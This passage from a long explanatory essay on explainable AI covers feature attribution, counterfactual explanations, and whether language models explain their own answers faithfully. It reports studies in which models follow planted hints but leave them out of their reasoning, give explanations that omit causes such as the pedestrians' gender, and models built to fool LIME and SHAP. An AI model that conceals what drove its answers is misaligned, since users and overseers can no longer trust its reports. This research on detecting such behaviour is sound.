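There may be no neutral baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has one, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows that explanations of forecasts for a simple chaotic system changed when the baseline moved from the system's average state to a state at its edge. It warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one that differs most from the baseline.

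We also have to decide whether the filled-in values should fit the remaining features. If we keep an applicant's high income and fill in the debt, we could draw the debt from all applicants or only from those with high incomes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent. Drawing from similar applicants avoids creating unrealistic ones, but it can give a high score to a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

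### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They expected the numbers to differ and did not count that as disagreement.

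Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

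Much of the agreement and disagreement between methods on the tabular data matches the different meanings of "important". The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and both measure sensitivity. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with the product of gradient and input, and both measure contribution. Each sensitivity method disagreed strongly with each contribution method. They could all be right, in the same way that applicant 6's score is most sensitive to missed payments but income accounts for more of its shortfall.

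Practitioners don't seem to choose between methods on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 other people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the times it was offered. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how new it was, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. Of 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two used a measure such as fidelity.

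Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky, because an explanation is most valuable when the model does something unexpected. A person who expects a classifier to rely on the animal would reject an explanation that highlights the snow, even if the classifier did rely on the snow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate when the developer has trained the model to produce it.

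### The impossibility theorem

Ana's Shapley values could not show which of two models she faced. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. Linear means that if the features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
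- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.
- The model comes from a family rich enough to behave one way in that neighbourhood and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any score. To see what follows, suppose a reader uses a feature's score to decide whether raising the feature would raise the output. Some models in the family call for the answer "yes" and others for "no". However the reader interprets the scores,

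lowest chance of a correct "yes" + lowest chance of a correct "no" ≤ 1

where each "lowest" is over all the models that call for that answer. Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin already reaches 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

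Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the baseline among the features, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Linear models are an exception because they have no interactions or curves, so a feature's contribution shows its effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model on changed inputs. The question about Ana's missed payment takes one run, but others can take many. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

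### Correlated features and retraining

Retraining a model can also change the list. If two features carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can include every feature, stay the same after retraining and be faithful to each model. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them.

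Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the data don't show which of two features matters more. This works well for describing what models trained on certain data tend to rely on, but it is less useful to an applicant, because a single model made the decision. If that model relied mainly on income, a reported tie between income and the debt ratio would be stable across retraining but wrong about that model.

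### Models built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs these methods depend on. They built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, but used harmless features on the unusual inputs that the methods generate. LIME and SHAP then often listed harmless features as the most important. Both methods could be fooled, LIME more easily than SHAP.

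Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *SHLIME* on records of criminal defendants, with nearly identical results. They also found that multiplying LIME's scores by SHAP's gave a combined score that was somewhat harder to fool. But they did not test the combination against a model designed to fool it, so a determined developer might still succeed.

Auditors therefore can't treat a harmless-looking list of features as proof that a model is fair. They can also examine the model's decisions on real records, where the bias of a model of this kind has to appear. Counting decisions by race would expose a model that uses only race, but a subtler bias would be harder to separate from the effects of correlated features.

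### Stating the question

Recent work has done more to spell out the assumptions behind attributions than to remove them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, what path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs to use, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. Not every method involves all five. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these choices with their attribution scores.

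Stating the baseline would remove much of the ambiguity in Ana's case, but it would not reveal the interaction between her debt and her missed payment. Scoring features together can reveal it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can represent some very simple functions that scores for single features cannot. Sun describes a similar approach for language models that check facts, where the model's verdict may depend on whether a name in the claim also appears in the evidence. A score for the pair of words can express this match, which separate scores cannot.

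The bank could tell Ana, "Compared with the typical applicant, you lost 10 points for your lower income, 4 for your larger debt, and 15 for missing a payment while your debt was above 10." These numbers also add up to 29. The bank can check each one by changing one feature and running the model again, but it could not check a score of −7.5 this way.

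## What does one learn from how a prediction could be flipped?

Changing one feature and running the model again can check a feature attribution, but the result can also serve as an explanation by itself. "With a debt of 10, you would have got the loan" is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people who receive automated decisions. They define one as a statement that the model returned one output because certain features had certain values, and would have returned another if those features had had different values and everything else had stayed the same.

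A statement like this describes how the decision depends on facts about the person. The company can provide it without disclosing its model, and the reader doesn't have to understand the model. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The EU's highest court has also suggested telling people how a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

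### The smallest change that works

Ana would have got the loan with an income of a million, but knowing this wouldn't help her. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the altered input *x*′ that reaches the desired output and is as close as possible to the original input *x*:

minimum over *x*′, maximum over *λ*, of *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input, and *y*′ is the desired output.
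- (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² is the squared gap between the two, which is zero when the altered input reaches the target.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily the gap counts compared with the distance. In practice, the program raises *λ* and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

The software that trains a model by adjusting its parameters can also run this search if it holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input instead.

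For Ana, let *f* be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let *y*′ be 1. If we change one feature at a time, we get:

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 59 instead of 50 | 20 | Approve |
| Debt of 10 instead of 12 | 30 | Approve |
| Debt of 11 instead of 12 | 13 | Refuse |
| No missed payment instead of one | 26 | Approve |

The bank can truthfully tell Ana about any of the three approvals. None of them reveals that missed payments count only when the debt is above 10, and even all four rows together don't show it. Suppose another bank has the same cut-off of 20 but uses this model:

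score = 31 + income − 5 × debt − 10 × missed payments

It also gives Ana a score of 11 and makes the same decision in every row of the table, but it penalises missed payments at every level of debt. If Ana cut her debt to 10 and then missed another payment, the first bank would approve her with a score of 30 and the second would refuse her with a score of 11.

### How the measure of distance picks the answer

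The nearest approval depends on how we compare 9 units of income with 2 units of debt or one missed payment. We could count units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. Among the ten applicants, that deviation is 10 for income, 3 for debt and 1 for missed payments. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) uses percentiles instead, so a change is larger if it moves the applicant past more people.

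| Change | In plain units | Divided by the median absolute deviation | In percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 59 | 9 | 0.90 | **10** |
| Debt of 10 | 2 | **0.67** | 30 |
| No missed payment | **1** | 1.00 | 40 |

Each measure selects a different change, shown in bold. Ana might hear about her missed payment, her debt or her income, depending on a technical setting she probably doesn't know about.

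Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distances, the program mostly changed the earlier grade averages, because these vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. It produced some impossible averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With distances based on the median absolute deviation, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores.

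For both Black students in the example, the program also changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but didn't include a change of race. A counterfactual can therefore show that a feature mattered, but a feature's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that it didn't matter.

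### Explaining a decision and advising a person

Ana can't undo a missed payment. Learning that she would have got the loan without it still helps her understand the decision, and she could contest the refusal if the bank's record were wrong. But it is useless as advice unless the bank stops counting missed payments after a while.

Ustun and colleagues deal with advice separately. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. To find the best action *a*, they solve:

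minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

*A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to a person with features *x*. It excludes changes to fixed features such as age, and it can allow a feature to change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost function measures how hard each action is. For linear models, the program either finds the easiest action that would flip the prediction or proves that there isn't one, usually in less than a tenth of a second.

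A proof that nothing a person can do would change a prediction can be more important than any advice on how to change it. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that controls how many features a model uses. The setting had little effect on accuracy, but at one extreme everyone had some way to obtain credit, while at the other many people had none. For those who still had a way, the median change they needed to make also rose, from 20 percentiles to 39. Ustun and colleagues traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Recording only recent defaults would let people recover from an old one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to make this change.

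However, restricting counterfactuals to things people can change can hide the main reason for a decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan mainly because of their race, the easiest way for them to get approved might be to earn a little more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such advice could mislead people into believing the outcome was under their control. Someone who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the feature they can't change.

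### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual advice relies on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data alone show how to compare changes in different features.
- The features matter only for this decision, and not elsewhere in the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes.

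Even a simple instruction such as "increase your income" can fail the first test. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets the length of their employment, which a lender may count against them. Ana could take a job that pays the extra 9 but requires a car, and borrow 3 to buy the car. Her score would then be 59 − 30 − 15 = 14, and the bank would refuse her again.

The training data can't show how much a change would burden a particular person either. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure measures how hard it is for Ana to get a raise. A change may also conflict with a person's other plans. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance, for example, shouldn't stay in the old one to qualify for a loan.

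Models can also respond to a feature in unexpected ways. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would pass the favoured range. Lenders also set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend, so a borrower who follows the advice may get an expensive loan without learning how to qualify for a cheap one.

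### Features that move together

When changing one feature also changes others, advice that ignores this can recommend a larger change than necessary, as well as be ineffective. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender requires salary + 5 × savings to be at least $225,000, and this person reaches only $200,000. Changing one feature at a time gives two counterfactuals, a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salaries. A raise of $10,000 is then enough, because it adds $3,000 in savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

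To find such actions, Karimi and colleagues use a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. The person's new value for a feature *i* is:

- *xᵢ* + *δᵢ* if the person changes it directly, where *δᵢ* is the size of the change
- *xᵢ* + *gᵢ*(new causes) − *gᵢ*(old causes) if they don't, where *gᵢ* is the equation for that feature

Savings therefore become 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000. The program then looks for the easiest set of actions that leads to an approval once all their effects are counted. This also allows for features that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score.

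On a German credit dataset, following the advice from earlier methods took 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another. But Karimi and colleagues calculated the effort with a causal model they had fitted themselves, so these figures hold only if that causal model is right. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that people rarely know the true causal model, and that a wrong one can lead to advice that takes more effort than necessary or doesn't even work.

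Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models, partly because these are hard to build and explain, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records. If the bank had recorded Ana's debt as 12 when it was really 10, correcting the record wouldn't affect her income or anything else about her, so it would be right to change one feature and hold the others fixed. Doing so would be wrong only if Ana had to pay off the debt herself.

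### When the model changes before the person does

Following advice takes time, and the bank may update its model in the meantime. If the bank raised its cut-off to 21 while Ana was working towards an income of 59, she would fall one point short. If she reduced her debt to 10 instead, she would have points to spare, but if the bank meanwhile started to count missed payments for debts above 9, she would score 15. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) calls cases where an update invalidates earlier advice "unfortunate counterfactual events".

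Recommending more than the smallest change that would flip a prediction gives some protection against later updates to the model. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves a trade-off between the effort that advice requires and the risk that an update will invalidate it. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for actions that would still work after a range of model changes, and show that the extra effort is limited. But De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, find that even robust methods can fail if the world keeps changing. Their own method needs a forecast of those changes.

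The advice can also cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that selects software engineers partly by how active they are on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rejected applicants who learn this can use a tool that posts trivial updates every day. Once many people do so, activity no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model ignores it. A master's degree would remain useful because studying for it teaches people to program.

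König and colleagues simulated this process in several settings. In one, based on real college grades, retraining reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice. Karimi and colleagues' causal advice did just as badly, because it is also designed to change the prediction rather than the applicant's real qualifications. Advice restricted to changes that would improve those qualifications kept working in every setting. The simulations were a severe test, since König and colleagues made the superficial changes easier than the useful ones, but superficial changes are often easier for real applicants too.

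A lender could instead honour its advice even if the model changes. Barocas and colleagues attribute this idea to Wachter and colleagues, who argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. This would protect Ana from updates, but the bank would bear the risk of lending on outdated terms.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the company chooses which one to send. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that a decision may have no counterfactual of the most concise types, but can have very many of the types that always exist. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more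 years of work. This is true, but Bob's model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have told her that instead.

Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't the best available according to the provider's own ranking. A provider can avoid being caught by choosing the ranking after seeing the counterfactuals. In one of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes changes gender, but a standard distance measure ranks one that leaves gender alone first, so the provider can report that it ranked by distance.

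Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor with the provider's full code could catch a provider who claimed to pick the counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex or family status. The first ten cases contained nothing suspicious, and only 8 of the first 100 contradicted the claim. Chance also made detection harder, because the program they used returns the first valid counterfactual it happens to find. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the runs that didn't. They therefore recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect abuse later.

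Sending several counterfactuals leaves the company less room to choose. Ustun and colleagues' program produces a "flipset", a list of low-cost actions that each change a different combination of features. If Ana's features are whole numbers, she has four ways to get the loan that she couldn't make any smaller:

- an income of 59
- a debt of 10
- no missed payment
- a debt of 11 and an income of 57

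The last item is informative because reducing the debt from 12 to 11 lowers the income she needs by only 2, but reducing it to 10 makes her present income enough. A careful reader could work out that something changes at a debt of 10, but not that it involves missed payments. To explain that, the bank would have to add a statement about more than one case, such as "missed payments don't count if your debt is 10 or less".

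Another remedy is to publish the cost function, which sets how hard each change is assumed to be. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their default treats a shift of one percentile as equally hard for every feature, and they let experts change it. Barocas and colleagues consider disclosing the method an absolute minimum. But a published cost function still can't show what is hard for a particular person. The company could ask applicants for more information about their lives, which would reduce their privacy, or let them explore changes for themselves.

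Summarizing the changes that would flip the predictions for many people can reveal patterns that no one person's explanation would show. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on adults of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then adjusted both to approve the same share of people. To get credit, the typical young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second. Each young adult could have received accurate advice from the second model without learning that it made credit much harder to get for their whole age group.

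All these remedies disclose more about the model. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will allow much exploration, because applicants could use the answers to reconstruct the model or game it. They suggest a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Such a duty would prohibit what Bob did, but Hinns and colleagues' results suggest it would be hard to enforce without a fixed procedure.

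### Can language models find their own smallest flip?

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. This resembles the counterfactual simulation tests described earlier, except that the model has to predict its own output. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way on three simple tasks. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

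Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so Mayne and colleagues could record a model's prediction for every input and find the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and gave it the altered input in a fresh conversation, so that its earlier answer couldn't influence the new one.

When asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped the prediction every time, but on average it overshot the smallest change that would have worked by 16% of the greatest possible distance on the income task, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked to make a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89%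 of the changes were as small as possible.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change and explained how they would measure it, the models made the opposite mistake and suggested changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income task, the share of answers that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%. Across the tasks, an average of 14.9% of answers were now exactly right, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The earlier answers were like advising Ana to earn a million, and the new ones were like advising her to cut her debt only to 11.

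A likely cause of the failures is that the models didn't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never considered whether a change would flip its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. Instructing it to predict itself raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The models' predictions were not simply too erratic to explain. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test.

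Later work gives a more favourable picture of larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't check whether smaller edits would have worked, because there are too many possible texts to try. Their results therefore don't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding the smallest change. Both studies used models released by mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

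Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the models name the most important words before editing them. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they flipped the prediction less often. A user who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones. Running the model on the edited text shows whether the edit flips the prediction. For inputs as simple as a loan application, a program can find the smallest change that flips the prediction without asking the model to explain itself.

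## Can a language model explain itself in words?

A language model can explain an answer in its user's language and respond to follow-up questions. Words can also express what other forms of explanation leave out. The sentence "missed payments count against you only if your debt is above 10" describes the interaction that Ana's Shapley values did not show, and most applicants could understand it.

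Words are also the hardest form to check. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, and the model rejects Ana's application, explaining that her debt is high for her income. The model was trained on many explanations written by people, so it could write this plausible sentence whatever caused the refusal. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation behind a feature attribution, but no fixed procedure links this sentence to the computation that produced the refusal. The explanation also gives no figure for "high", so Ana can't tell what change to her application would prove it wrong.

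### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

Sun distinguishes free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes before its answer. Because a language model produces text one token at a time, with each token depending on the text so far, chain-of-thought reasoning can influence the answer, but an explanation written afterward can't. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a great deal of this reasoning.

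A tester can check whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing them. Suppose the bank's language model writes "50 − 24 − 15 = 11" before it refuses Ana. The tester replaces the 24 with 4, so that the total becomes 31, and lets the model continue. If it now approves the loan, the refusal depended on the written sum. If it still refuses, the sum may have had no effect on the decision. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues made such changes to the reasoning of Claude models, such as cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

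A model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still leave out a cause. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to overstate the risk in its written steps, and those steps might then lead it to refuse the application. Someone reading the steps would not learn that the postcode had affected the decision.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers rarely know all the causes of an answer, but they can plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence:

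acknowledgement rate = switched answers that credit the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Models such as GPT-3.5 followed the hints but justified their answers on other grounds. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) confirmed the pattern. Researchers read 1,040 answers that agreed with a planted bias. The reasoning never mentioned most kinds of bias, and the highest rate of mention for any kind was 14%.

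The first reasoning models did better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. A Qwen model correctly answered "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the question mentioned that a Stanford professor had chosen it. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam had built the mounds. A second language model judged whether each response credited the cue, and did not accept mere repetition of it. These are the acknowledgement rates:

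| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When the user merely asked, "Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

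Chua and Evans suggest that training may have taught ordinary models to leave hints out of their reasoning. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. A response that expresses doubt and then defers to a professor looks worse than a confident one. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it strongly preferred those that hid the hint. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have the reward models that the companies used. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, so it did less to favor reasoning that looks good.

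The models' reasoning was still incomplete when there was less pressure. Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

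Young then gave the same six types of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that gave the user's opinion.

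A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap may have simpler causes. Final answers are usually short summaries, and a keyword can match reasoning that repeats a hint without crediting it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

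The exact rates are uncertain. Young applied three classifiers to the same responses, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Hint tests also provide better evidence against an explanation than for it. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. But reasoning that mentions a hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still leave out other causes of the answer that the researchers didn't plant.

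### Do self-explanations help predict a model's answers?

Newer models change their answers to match planted hints less often, so there are fewer switched answers to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a counterfactual simulation test with language models as the readers. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer about a second record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it.

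The researchers summarise the results as the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations) / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A rise from 50% to 59% would give only 0.18, because the possible improvement is larger. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

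Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each of five predictors made every prediction, and the researchers averaged their results.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but helpfulness had no clear relationship with size among the leading companies' own models.

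No explanation could have produced a gain of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91.0% for one Gemma model. The actual explanations produced gains of about 35% for both. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

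Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the car should still have driven straight on under that principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

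This case suggests that the pedestrians' gender influenced the decision and that the explanation left it out. In the income task, however, explanations were most often misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation. Changing sex, race or age made little difference, so concealed bias was not the usual pattern. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

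### Does a correct prediction show that the explanation is true?

There is a good argument that it does. A false account of what matters should make wrong predictions when the relevant features change, as GPT-5.2's principle did. If Ana's explanation correctly predicts what happens both when her debt is 10 and when her missed payment is removed, it has passed the kind of test that Woodward's account of causes requires.

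Mayne and colleagues add a comparison with explanations from other models. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation would do, the replacement should have helped just as much. Instead, the models' own explanations did slightly better in every family:

| Family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
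|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Some of the difference could come from the written reasoning, which a model can use when it explains its answer. But the Gemma models don't write such reasoning, and their own explanations still had a 1.7-point advantage.

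The same table is also the best evidence against the inference. The other models had no access to the computation they were explaining, yet their explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of the gain must come from something any capable model can supply, such as a sensible account of why a patient with these symptoms might have heart disease. Such an account often helps predict what a similar model will do, whether or not it describes the computation behind the original answer.

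A false explanation can also predict well when features are correlated, as happened with the surrogates that left out race. If the bank's language model relied on postcodes, and people in one area tended to have large debts, an explanation based on debt would often predict the model's decisions correctly. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid absurd combinations, such as patients with medically inconsistent details, but this makes some causes harder to separate.

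An explanation that helps readers predict a model's answers is therefore evidence about which inputs matter, and the evidence is stronger when the changes to the inputs separate the likely causes. Better prediction doesn't show that the model went through the steps in the explanation. An average gain in prediction also doesn't show that any one explanation is true, because some explanations mislead everyone and readers can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The models had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning in these tasks, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to hide something.

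### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers behind its output. This is the kind of translation that Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards in December 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two further copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token and describes them in words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as:

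variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

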